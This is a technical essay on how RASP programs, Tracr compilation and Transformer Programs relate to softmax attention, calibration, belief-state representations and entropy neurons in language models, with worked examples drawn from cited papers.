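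Real hardware also limits the number of distinct scores. A head that stores its scores in 16 bits has at most 65,536 distinct values, so the exact construction always applies, apart from rounding in the sums. But a program with 65,536 selectors for one head would be useless as an explanation.

In exact arithmetic, RASP can compute the softmax average even with unlimited scores, because its elementwise operations can be almost any function. A program could use one average and one count to pack the whole prefix into the digits of a single number, and one elementwise function could then unpack the digits and compute the head's output. This shows that RASP has the expressive power, but only by putting the entire algorithm inside one function.

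### How Tracr makes softmax imitate a selector

Tracr has the opposite problem, because it must produce equal weights and zeros with softmax. The factor of 100 by which it multiplies attention scores, known as the inverse temperature, makes this possible. Before scaling, marked positions score 1, unmarked ones 0 and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token 1/2. For a selector that marks two of three positions, the weights at three settings are:

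| Inverse temperature | Each marked position | Unmarked position | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 × 10^−44 | 10^−22 |

At 100 the pattern is binary for all practical purposes.

Because of the tiny weights, the compiled network can have a finite log loss where the program's is infinite. At the end of "a b a c a b a", the bigram program gives "a" a probability of 0, so its log loss would be infinite if "a" came next. In the compiled network, the four unmarked copies of "a" still contribute about e^−100 each, so the log loss would be about 99.7 nats, unless the hardware rounded these weights to zero.

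This method relies on a clear gap between the scores. Tracr accepts only categorical keys and queries, so before scaling, every position other than BOS scores exactly 0 or 1. If it allowed numerical scores of 0.50 and 0.51, multiplying them by 100 would leave a difference of 1. Softmax would then give the two positions weights of 0.27 and 0.73, instead of weighting them equally or selecting only one.

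Tracr uses a different BOS score to compute `selector_width`. It gives BOS the same score as a marked position, so BOS is always one of the positions in the average. The head then averages a value that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else. If the selector marks w positions, the result is

x = 1/(1 + w),

and an MLP recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With three marked positions, x is 1/4 and the MLP returns 3. With none, x is 1 and the MLP returns 0. The results get closer together as the count rises: for 100 and 101 marked positions, the two values of x differ by less than 0.0001.

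Weiss and colleagues compute the count the same way in plain RASP. Their program uses "or" to add the first position to the selector, and needs a second selector to correct the count if the input has no BOS token. Tracr makes `selector_width` a built-in operation because the efficient version uses BOS, which RASP programs cannot access.

### Why one head cannot join two selectors with "or"

RASP's "or" creates a binary pattern that a single softmax head generally cannot reproduce. Suppose selector A marks positions 1 and 2, and selector B marks positions 2 and 3. "A or B" should give each position a weight of 1/3. Adding the two score matrices, the obvious way to build it, gives scores of 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying these scores by 100 before the softmax gives position 2 virtually all the weight, because both selectors marked it. Without the multiplication, the weights are still unequal, at 0.21,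 0.58 and 0.21.

The same sum works for "and". A position scores 2 if both selectors mark it and at most 1 otherwise, so a sharp softmax keeps the right positions. The compiler only has to raise the BOS score to 3/2. "Not" is also easy, because the programmer can negate the comparison inside the selector. These two operators are normally enough to build every other one, including "or". Lindner and colleagues explain that this fails here because their "and" gives the right weights only after the softmax, so its scores are no longer the zeros and ones that the next operator needs.

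They then prove a more general result, Lemma F.1, for two selectors that use separate variables, which the network stores in separate dimensions. If some score matrix produces "or" as the temperature approaches zero, then either one of the selectors is constant, or both are "rank-1", meaning that each marks the same keys for every query for which it marks any. For example, "the key is the letter a" is rank-1, but "the key is the same letter as the query" is not, because it marks different keys for different queries.

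A short calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. For a fixed query, a head's score is linear in the key vector, so each position's score is the sum of a part from A's key variable and a part from B's. Its softmax weight is therefore a product of two factors. If A and B each mark some keys and not others, the weights satisfy

w(both) × w(neither) = w(A only) × w(B only).

"Or" needs positive weights for "both", "A only" and "B only", and zero for "neither". The left side would then be zero and the right side positive, which is impossible at any temperature. "And" causes no conflict because both sides are zero. The calculation also excludes many pairs of rank-1 selectors, such as "the key is the letter a" or "the key is at an even position". Lindner and colleagues leave the rank-1 case to future work.

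A programmer can implement "or" by combining the variables into pairs, as for add-one smoothing, but the number of dimensions is then the product of the two variables' original dimensions. When both selectors compare the same two variables, "or" is easy because the programmer can put it inside the comparison.

Counts offer another way to get the average, as they did for softmax weights. If A marks n(A) positions with mean m(A), and similarly for the others, the mean over "A or B" is

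(n(A) m(A) + n(B) m(B) − n(A and B) m(A and B)) / (n(A) + n(B) − n(A and B)).

With values of 10, 20 and 30 in the example, this is (30 + 50 − 20)/3 = 20, the correct average. One softmax head can thus perform an operation that takes several selectors in RASP, though a transformer can also need several heads to implement a single joined selector.

### The numeric extension that Weiss and colleagues discuss

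The numeric extension that Lindner and colleagues mention is narrower than their description suggests, and Weiss and colleagues label it theoretical. It adds `score`, which multiplies a number at each key position by a number at each query position and returns the products as a matrix. It also adds `select_best`, which takes this matrix and an ordinary selector and keeps only the highest-scoring position that the selector marks in each row.

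With keys 0, 1 and 2 and a query of 1, the scores are 0, 1 and 2. If the selector marks all three positions, `select_best` keeps only the third. The output is still a binary selector, 0.335 away from the softmax weights. An ordinary selector that marks the last two positions comes closer.

Weiss and colleagues wanted `select_best` for matching brackets of several types, where each closing bracket pairs with the last earlier opening bracket at the same depth. Their program in plain RASP first numbers the brackets at each depth. `select_best` makes this step unnecessary and saves a layer and two heads, but it doesn't provide weighted averages. Those would require `aggregate` to apply softmax to the scores, as it does in D-RASP.

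### Saturated attention

`select_best` is close to saturated, or average-hard, attention, which averages equally over every position with the highest score. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0, 0 and 1, while scores of 0, 2 and 2 give 0, 1/2 and 1/2. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that softmax approaches this pattern as its temperature falls to zero. A RASP selector that marks at least one position is the special case of saturated attention in which every score is 0 or 1.

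Lindner and colleagues claim that binary attention limits RASP, citing *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2022). The gates in a threshold circuit test whether enough of their inputs are true, and constant depth means that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The result limits what saturated attention can compute, but it does not show that softmax attention can do more, and softmax transformers have similar limits. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a logic with majority quantifiers, which test whether a condition holds in most positions, can express transformers whose precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

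### Imitating hard attention on long inputs

At a fixed temperature, attention stops approximating a binary selector once the input is long enough. Suppose one position scores 1, the rest score 0, and the inverse temperature is 3. Each of the other positions has about 5% of the matching position's weight, so with twenty of them the match has about half of the total. At Tracr's setting of 100, the match's share would fall to half only with around 10^43 other positions.

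In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ask when one set of parameters can work at every input length. An earlier theorem by Hahn is an obstacle for softmax transformers with fixed parameters, bounded position embeddings and position-wise operations that cannot magnify small differences without limit. In these transformers, changing one input token changes any output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the input length. With hard attention, changing one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any length.

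Yang and colleagues make softmax attention approximate the selection of a single position by lowering the temperature as the input grows, or by letting the position embeddings grow. For example, one basic operation in B-RASP reads the rightmost position that meets a condition. Every matching position has the same score, so softmax alone would average over all of them. The construction adds a bonus of j/(2n) to the score of position j, which favours positions further to the right. The bonus is at most 1/2, so it can't lift a non-matching position above a matching one. Every score is then multiplied by 6n, so matches at neighbouring positions differ by 3, and the output is within 4e^−3, or about 0.2, of the value at the rightmost match.

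If the correct value is 0 or 1, a small MLP can remove an error of 0.2 by mapping anything up to 1/4 to 0 and anything from 3/4 upwards to 1. The next layer then receives an exact answer. This works because only two answers are possible. A probability can have any value from 0 to 1, so 0.65 could be correct or could be an inexact 2/3, and an MLP can't reliably correct it.

Yang and colleagues run into this problem when they simulate average-hard attention in general, because its values do not come from a finite set. They show that a softmax transformer with the same parameters can approximate it if the temperature is somewhat below the gap between the highest score and the next one. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), softmax and average-hard attention give identical weights if the temperature is low enough that the computer rounds the exponentials of all lower scores, relative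 to the highest, to zero. Fractions such as 2/3 are then preserved, apart from ordinary rounding.

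## Calibration and uncertainty about a hidden cause

A program can compute 2/3 exactly and still forecast badly if it gives that probability to events that happen half the time. Calibration therefore depends on the source of the text as well as the program. A source with a single hidden cause is simple enough to analyze exactly.

### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly, writing down a letter each time. The a-heavy coin gives "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and the b-heavy coin does the reverse. A predictor sees the letters but not the coin.

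Every "a" is four times as likely with the a-heavy coin, and every "b" is four times as likely with the b-heavy one. If d is the number of a's minus the number of b's, the odds in favour of the a-heavy coin are therefore 4^d to 1. The probability that the next letter is "a" is

p(d) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4^d / (1 + 4^d).

After "aa" the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 13/17, or about 0.76. After "aab" the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.68. The probability never exceeds 0.8, because even someone certain of the coin would be unsure of the next toss.

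The table compares this exact forecast with four others on long strings, half of them from each coin.

| Forecast for the next letter | Calibrated | Top letter correct | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each letter | yes | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.68 for whichever letter came first in the string | yes | 68% | 0.63 |
| exact p(d) | yes | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for the more frequent letter so far | no | 80% | 0.93 |
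| 1 for the more frequent letter so far | no | 80% | infinite |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all letters are "a", but it is the same for every string. The forecast of 0.99 gives the likelier letter the higher probability as often as the exact forecast does, but has a higher log loss than the constant forecast. A program that outputs only 0 or 1 is calibrated only if it never makes a mistake, which is impossible here.

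Log loss penalises both faults. Its expected value is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known, plus the average KL divergence of the forecasts from the frequencies that follow them. The second term is zero when the forecasts are calibrated. For the forecast of 0.99, the two terms are 0.50 and 0.43 nats.

### Computing the exact forecast

The exact forecast is easy to write in RASP, using the causal mode:

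```
n_a = selector_width(select(tokens, "a", ==))
n_b = selector_width(select(tokens, "b", ==))
odds = 4 ** (n_a - n_b)
p_a = 0.2 + 0.6 * odds / (1 + odds)
```

The program adds up evidence about the coin, then converts it into a forecast for the next letter. If it instead added ln 4 to a letter's logit each time that letter appeared, it would give "a" a probability of 16/17 after "aa". That is the correct probability that the coin is a-heavy, but it is much too high as a forecast that the next letter is "a".

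Tracr should handle this program more easily than add-one smoothing, because the output depends only on the difference between the two counts. For inputs of up to 1,000 letters, that difference has 2,001 possible values, compared with about a million pairs of counts.

As with add-one smoothing, the fraction of a's is not enough to compute the forecast. The strings "aab" and "aabaab" are both two-thirds a's, but d, the number of a's minus the number of b's, is 1 for "aab" and 2 for "aabaab", so the exact forecasts are 0.68 and 0.76. A transformer without position embeddings that only averages uniformly over the letters cannot distinguish the two strings. It can if its averages include the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which Tracr also uses for counting. With a value of 1 for "a", −1 for "b" and 0 for BOS, the average over BOS and the n letters so far is d/(n + 1). Dividing this by the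 weight of BOS, 1/(n + 1), gives d. For "aab" this is 1/4 divided by 1/4, and for "aabaab" it is 2/7 divided by 1/7.

Rounding can make these values less precise in long strings, as it can with Tracr's counts. This error rarely matters for these coins because d usually moves away from zero by about 0.6 per letter and the forecast soon stops changing.

### What a finite number of states can predict

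B-RASP, the dialect with only Boolean variables, cannot store d. A program with m Boolean variables at each position has at most 2^m combinations of values there, so even if a table assigns a next-token distribution to every combination, the program can make at most 2^m different forecasts. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) build language models from logical formulas in this way. They prove that these models are equivalent to transformers that attend only to the rightmost best match and have no position embeddings, and to a class of finite automata called counter-free. The exact predictor for the two coins needs a different forecast for each of the infinitely many values of d, so it lies outside this class.

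This argument excludes only a perfect match. Since p(d) quickly approaches 0.2 or 0.8, every other forecast is within 0.0006 of one of the eleven from p(−5) to p(5). The more serious problem is that a finite automaton cannot always select the right one of the eleven. There are infinitely many strings of only a's but finitely many states, so two such strings of very different lengths must lead to the same state. Suppose the same number of b's, halfway between the two lengths, is then appended to both. The exact forecast is close to 0.2 for the string with fewer a's and close to 0.8 for the other, but the automaton gives the same forecast for both, so it must be wrong by almost 0.3 on at least one of them.

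Such strings can be extremely rare. For example, a program can replace d with a counter that goes up by one for "a" and down by one for "b" but stays between −K and K. B-RASP can implement this counter because its automaton is counter-free, meaning that repeating any string eventually stops changing the state. With the a-heavy coin, upward steps are four times as likely as downward ones, so in the long run the probability that the counter has value c is proportional to 4^c. The average gap between the program's forecast and the exact one is then about 0.9 × (2K + 1)/4^(K+1).

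| Cap K | States | Average gap in the long run | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0024 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.0000045 | 0.60 |

With a cap of 5, twenty a's followed by ten b's leave the counter at −5, so it gives "a" a probability of 0.20. The true difference is 10, which makes the exact forecast 0.80. But the a-heavy coin produces ten b's in ten tosses only about once in ten million tries. The counter's average log loss is only 0.0004 nats higher than for a predictor that is told which coin is in use, so a test on random strings would almost certainly miss the problem.

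The capped counter is also slightly miscalibrated. Early in a string, a value of 1 means that d is 1, and 0.68 is the right forecast. Late in a string, a value of 1 usually means that the counter reached its cap and then came partway back. The odds for the a-heavy coin are then 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and "a" follows about 76% of the time. Replacing 0.68 with 0.76 in the output table would fix this for long strings. Any finite-state program can be calibrated for a given source if its table assigns each state the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. Finite memory limits how informative the forecasts can be, but calibrating them requires no extra memory.

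C-RASP avoids the rare failures because it counts exactly. Ten comparisons, from d ≥ −4 to d ≥ 5, select one of the eleven forecasts. A table outside the program could turn these ten Boolean values into a probability within 0.0006 of the exact one on every string. A two-state weighted automaton that follows both coins at once also works, although no deterministic automaton can match it.

A capped counter can cause larger errors when it generates text, because each letter it produces becomes part of its own input. With a cap of 2, the counter takes about 39 letters on average to move from one end of its range to the other, so a long text looks as if someone kept swapping the coins. Trained models have a related problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss, and describes earlier findings that the two match at first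 but that entropy per token rises as the model generates more. The paper attributes the rise to accumulated errors.

### Belief states in trained transformers

The coin example is a simple hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves between hidden states and emits tokens. Here the hidden state is the coin, which never changes. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far. After "aa", it is (16/17, 1/17).

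An ideal observer updates the belief state after each token. For each token x, a matrix T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. If η is the current belief state, written as a row, the next one is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. For the coins, T(a) has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from (0.8, 0.2) after one "a", another "a" gives (0.64, 0.04), which sums to 0.68. Dividing by this sum gives (16/17, 1/17). The sum is also the probability that the observer gave to the second "a" before seeing it.

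The order of the tosses makes no difference here, so a count can replace the sequence of updates. If the person sometimes swapped the coins, recent tosses would matter more than earlier ones, and d would no longer be enough.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained transformers represent such beliefs. They trained a transformer on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle, and the reachable ones form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs recovered this fractal, even when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

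In Mess3, as with the two coins, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so this result alone can't show which of them the transformer represents. A second process, made of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, can show this because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found the beliefs by combining the activations of all layers, although the final layer did not contain them all. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer thus kept information that it needed for predicting later tokens but not the next one.

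The update rule handles one token at a time, but a transformer processes a long string in a fixed number of layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building the same geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. Beliefs about many hidden causes can also take a lot of space to store. Ten independent causes with two states each have 1,024 joint states, but ten numbers are enough if the causes stay independent given the text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers store beliefs about such causes in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream. A RASP program could also save space by keeping one set of variables for each cause.

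### Beliefs inferred from a prompt

Shai and colleagues trained each transformer on the process they tested it on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead used six ordinary language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, 30 of them designed for the study. The model first had to infer the process from the prompt, and its predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear regressions fitted to later positions recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

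High R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because in three of the four HMM families, activations from strings of independent letters also gave surprisingly accurate estimates of beliefs based on the last few letters. A better test is whether the activations predict the beliefs more accurately than the exact next-token probabilities do. They did in two families, Wing and Strata. Results for a third were mixed, and the test cannot be applied to Mess3.

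Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. Doing this in the later layers moved the output towards the distribution implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not move it towards that distribution. However, next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the edit could have worked only by changing the encoded next-token probabilities. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether the other information in the belief state affects predictions beyond the current position.

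*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 language models with standard prediction algorithms on 75 HMM settings. Beliefs were again easy to recover from the activations, but this did not always mean that the model used them. In a setting with noisy tokens and slowly changing hidden states, the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B already contained the beliefs, but replacing those activations did not change the prediction as expected. In OLMo-2-1B the replacement failed altogether, despite a high R².

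The representation with the strongest effect on predictions came from an algorithm that learns weights for the last few tokens. A one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model also used a limited window, and its output weights closely matched the best weights for the last eight tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the best forecast from a finite window rather than carrying out the full sequence of belief updates. The one-layer network is limited evidence because they chose the smallest network that could solve the task.

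A forecast from a window of recent tokens can come close to the exact forecast when the hidden state changes often, because old tokens soon stop being useful for prediction. For the two coins, which never change, the best forecast from the last eight letters is calibrated, but its loss is about 0.017 nats higher than that of a forecast that knows the coin. This gap is around 40 times the extra loss of the eleven-state counter. According to the papers, approximate beliefs can be read from activations, but this does not establish which program produces them.

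### Whether text resembles these processes

These HMMs have few hidden states and tokens, and the researchers know the correct belief at every step. Ordinary text has a vast number of possible causes that nobody has listed. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes with low entropy and distinctive geometry. A model might track beliefs on such sequences but use other methods on ordinary text.

Jerpelea (2026) raises this objection in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* and tries to answer it. He generated about 102 million tokens of text with Gemma-2-2B, adding one of eight directions to the model's activations at each token. The active direction followed a ring-shaped Markov chain, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text. A regression on its activations recovered the beliefs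 of an ideal observer, who knew the teacher model and the chain, with an R² of 0.49. The direction the regression rated most likely was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so learning the ring accounts for only about 0.08 of the R². Tracking the active direction was useful for the control model's training task too, and a model trained on text without added directions had a low R². The experiment supports belief tracking in realistic text, but the researcher added the cause artificially, and the representation was far less accurate than in the small HMMs.

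*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for beliefs about causes that nobody had planted. Levinson grouped features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups whose activity on web text seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If a group represents a belief, its position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one set of examples. None of the three randomly assembled control groups passed, according to the paper's text and the values in its results table, but one did according to the table's caption.

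A position within a triangle combines two numbers, so it could outperform a single feature without representing a belief. Only one group passed the test and also changed the model's text as expected when Levinson intervened on it. It scored 0.42 on that intervention, not far above the best control group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that no dataset of ordinary text provides correct beliefs for comparison.

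### Entropy neurons and layer normalisation

A model can also make its predictions more or less confident without changing the probabilities it assigns to particular causes. One way depends on layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. Before computing the logits, an ordinary transformer subtracts the mean from the final residual vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Anything that increases the standard deviation therefore shrinks the contribution of everything else in the vector.

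Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer scale the logits through normalisation. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. This hardly changes any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream vector larger, so normalisation scales all the logits down together.

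In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for "Mary", 1 for "the" and 0 for "John". If a neuron doubles the standard deviation without affecting the logits directly, they become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average while holding the normalisation factor fixed. This removed much of the effect that six entropy neurons had on the loss, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, including a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

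One of these neurons makes GPT-2 small less confident in its predictions when it copies repeated text, the situation in which induction heads are useful. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and limited the neuron's activation during the second copy to its average during the first, which reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Disabling the induction heads reduced the neuron's activation, which suggests that it responds to them. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

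RASP can express the same adjustment with an elementwise operation that multiplies every logit by the same number. Tracr can't compile that multiplication directly, and the method for translating transformers into D-RASP treats layer normalisation as linear. But both RASP and Tracr can handle the "token frequency neurons" that Stolfo and colleagues also describe, which raise or lower each logit according to how common the token is.

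Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models of all four sizes. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a constant, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. Replacing the activations of the three main entropy neurons with their averages no longer affected the loss.

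The models without normalisation were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The paper prints the original gap as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. These comparisons are with the original model, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning. The entropy neurons also became less important in the fine-tuned model that kept its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons alone can't explain such a large increase in overconfidence.

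The average loss can hide or exaggerate a model's overconfidence. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Their median losses were much closer, at 1.09 and 1.01 respectively. The researchers attribute the difference in averages to a few sequences on which the model without normalisation was extremely overconfident. When they removed sequences containing tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, its average loss fell to 2.40.

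Entropy neurons do not explain every difference in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds nearly the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, even though their confidence differs.

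## Programs learned by training: what survives discretisation

Weiss and colleagues thought that nobody could write a strong language model by hand in any programming language. Gradient descent might find programs too long for a person to write. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used it to train restricted transformers, which they call Transformer Programs, that can be converted into Python code. The network's choices are soft during training, and the conversion makes them discrete. The network's final scores for the possible answers stay real-valued until the last step.

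### The parts of a Transformer Program

As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions of the residual stream. A program starts with two categorical variables, the token and its position, and every attention head or MLP adds one more variable without overwriting the old ones. Each categorical variable can take k values, and k is the same throughout the program. Each component has a one-hot "gate" for each of its inputs, which selects one existing variable.

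A categorical attention head uses gates to choose a query variable, a key variable and a value variable, and a k-by-k table that assigns exactly one key value to each query value. At each position, the head looks for other positions with the assigned key value and copies the value variable from the nearest one. If nothing matches, it copies from the first position. The output is always a single category, so these heads never average values across positions.

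Numerical heads use the same kind of table but sum a number across all matching positions. In the first layer that number is always 1, so the head counts matches, like `selector_width` in RASP. Later heads can sum earlier counts. The results are always whole numbers with a known maximum.

An MLP reads two variables and returns one category. During training it is a small neural network. Two variables with k values each have only k² combinations, so the network can be converted to a lookup table by running it on every combination.

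Finally, a linear classifier computes a score for every possible answer. It has a real-valued weight for each pair of an answer and a categorical variable's value, and it multiplies each numerical variable by another weight. An answer's score is the sum of these contributions.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the method with strings of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter, such as "a1b2b2a". The program must return the number that followed the same letter earlier, which is 1 here. The trained program does this with a previous-token head and an induction head, and makes no mistakes on held-out strings.

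### Training with Gumbel-softmax

Gradient descent cannot adjust a gate directly, because a gate either selects a variable or does not. Friedman and colleagues therefore learn a probability for each alternative and sample from these probabilities during training. They use a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. If alternative i has probability π(i), its weight in a sample is

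w(i) = exp((ln π(i) + g(i)) / τ) / Σ exp((ln π(j) + g(j)) / τ),

where the sum runs over all alternatives j, each g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them.

Suppose a head has to choose between `tokens` and `positions` as its key variable, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the noise happens to be 0.2 and 0.9. The weights then depend on the temperature as follows:

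| Temperature | `tokens` | `positions` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |

At a temperature of 3, the head reads a blend of both variables, which no discrete program can do, but at 0.01 it effectively reads only one. Jang and colleagues explain that low temperatures give nearly discrete samples but noisy gradients, while high temperatures give smoother samples and less noisy gradients. Training therefore usually moves from high temperatures to low ones. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, usually over 250 passes through the data, and draw one sample per step.

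After training, the conversion keeps only the most probable alternative for each choice, so the head in the example would read `tokens`. The conversion then writes each head as a function with a series of "if" statements and each MLP as a lookup table.

### A distribution over programs and a distribution over answers

The 0.7 and 0.3 in this example are probabilities of candidate programs, not of next tokens, and they disappear when the head is fixed to `tokens`. A gate could give `tokens` a probability of 0.7 even in a program that sorts letters, where every answer is certain.

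The training objective averages the log losses of the sampled programs. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so for a given classifier, putting all the probability on the program with the lowest loss minimises the objective. One could instead keep the probabilities and average the answers of many sampled programs, as statisticians do when they are unsure which model is right, but the objective does not reward this.

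Suppose the next token is "x" or "y" with equal probability, and two programs give "x" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each has an expected log loss of 1.20 nats. The training objective averages the programs' losses, not their outputs, so it equals 1.20 however the probability is divided between the two programs. Averaging their outputs equally would give the correct forecast of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

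The distribution over answers comes from the classifier. Training uses its scores as logits and minimises log loss on the correct label. The classifier's weights remain real numbers when the model is converted to code. The extracted code adds up the scores for each label and returns the label with the highest total. Replacing that final step with a softmax would give a probability for every label.

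The classifier also lets separate components raise and lower the scores of particular answers, a kind of computation that RASP cannot model, according to the Tracr paper. In a sorting program, one head checks for a 1 in the sequence when processing positions near the start. If it finds one, its output makes 1 a likelier answer at the first two positions. In a program that labels names in news articles, a head copies information from the previous word. If that word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In", the program raises the score for the start of a place name.

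### A bigram model as a Transformer Program

These parts are enough to build the add-one smoothed bigram model exactly for short inputs, if each position can read itself and earlier positions. In the first layer, one head copies the previous token and an MLP gives each pair of previous and current tokens its own label. The second layer has one numerical head for each letter of the vocabulary, which counts the pairs that begin with the current token and end in that letter. An MLP turns this count, c, into a category, and the classifier gives that category a weight of ln(c + 1) for that letter.

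At the end of "a b a c a b a", the counts for "a", "b" and "c" are 0, 2 and 1. The scores are therefore ln 1 = 0, ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69, and softmax gives 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the same probabilities as the RASP program. The program doesn't need to divide, because softmax normalises the scores. Variables with ten values are enough for three letters and inputs of up to seven tokens. Friedman and colleagues used the same number of values for their letter-and-number task.

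The restrictions on Transformer Programs do not prevent them from computing next-token distributions, but with a realistic vocabulary, most of the program would be in the classifier. With twenty categorical variables of 32 values each, a classifier over 50,000 tokens would have 32 million weights, compared with about 38 million in the corresponding matrix in GPT-2 small. When Friedman and colleagues describe a sorting program as about 300 lines long, they exclude the classifier weights, which would determine its probabilities.

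### The language tasks have labels, not next tokens

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on two kinds of language task, named entity recognition and text classification, but not on predicting the next token of ordinary text. In named entity recognition, the program labels each word of a news sentence as part of the name of a person, organisation, place or other entity, or as none of these. It represents each of the 10,000 most common words with several categorical variables, and training determines which words share a value.

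The best program reached an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. F1 combines the share of predicted names that are right with the share of true names that the model finds. The program's score is for its discrete version, so the model was still useful on this task after discretisation. The standard transformer was also small and, apart from its initial word vectors, trained only on this dataset, so the comparison does not show that programs can match large pretrained models.

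On text classification, the accuracies were:

| Task | Word-count baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The program beat the word-count baseline on all four tasks, but the margin was small on three of them. Only the question task shows a large benefit from doing more than counting words.

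The letter-and-number task comes closest to language modelling, since each position can read only earlier ones and the label is usually the next token. But the researchers removed the uncertain cases. When a letter first appears, nothing in the string determines its number, so they made the correct answer a special "unknown" label. If all four numbers are equally likely, a language model should give each a probability of 1/4, with an unavoidable log loss of 1.39 nats. The program can instead predict "unknown" with near certainty and have almost no loss.

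### Learning the program is harder than expressing it

Transformer Programs were also less accurate on algorithmic tasks when inputs were longer. Friedman and colleagues trained programs that achieved over 99% accuracy on five of the seven RASP tasks at input lengths of up to 8 or 16. In the hardest settings they tried, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below that of a standard transformer.

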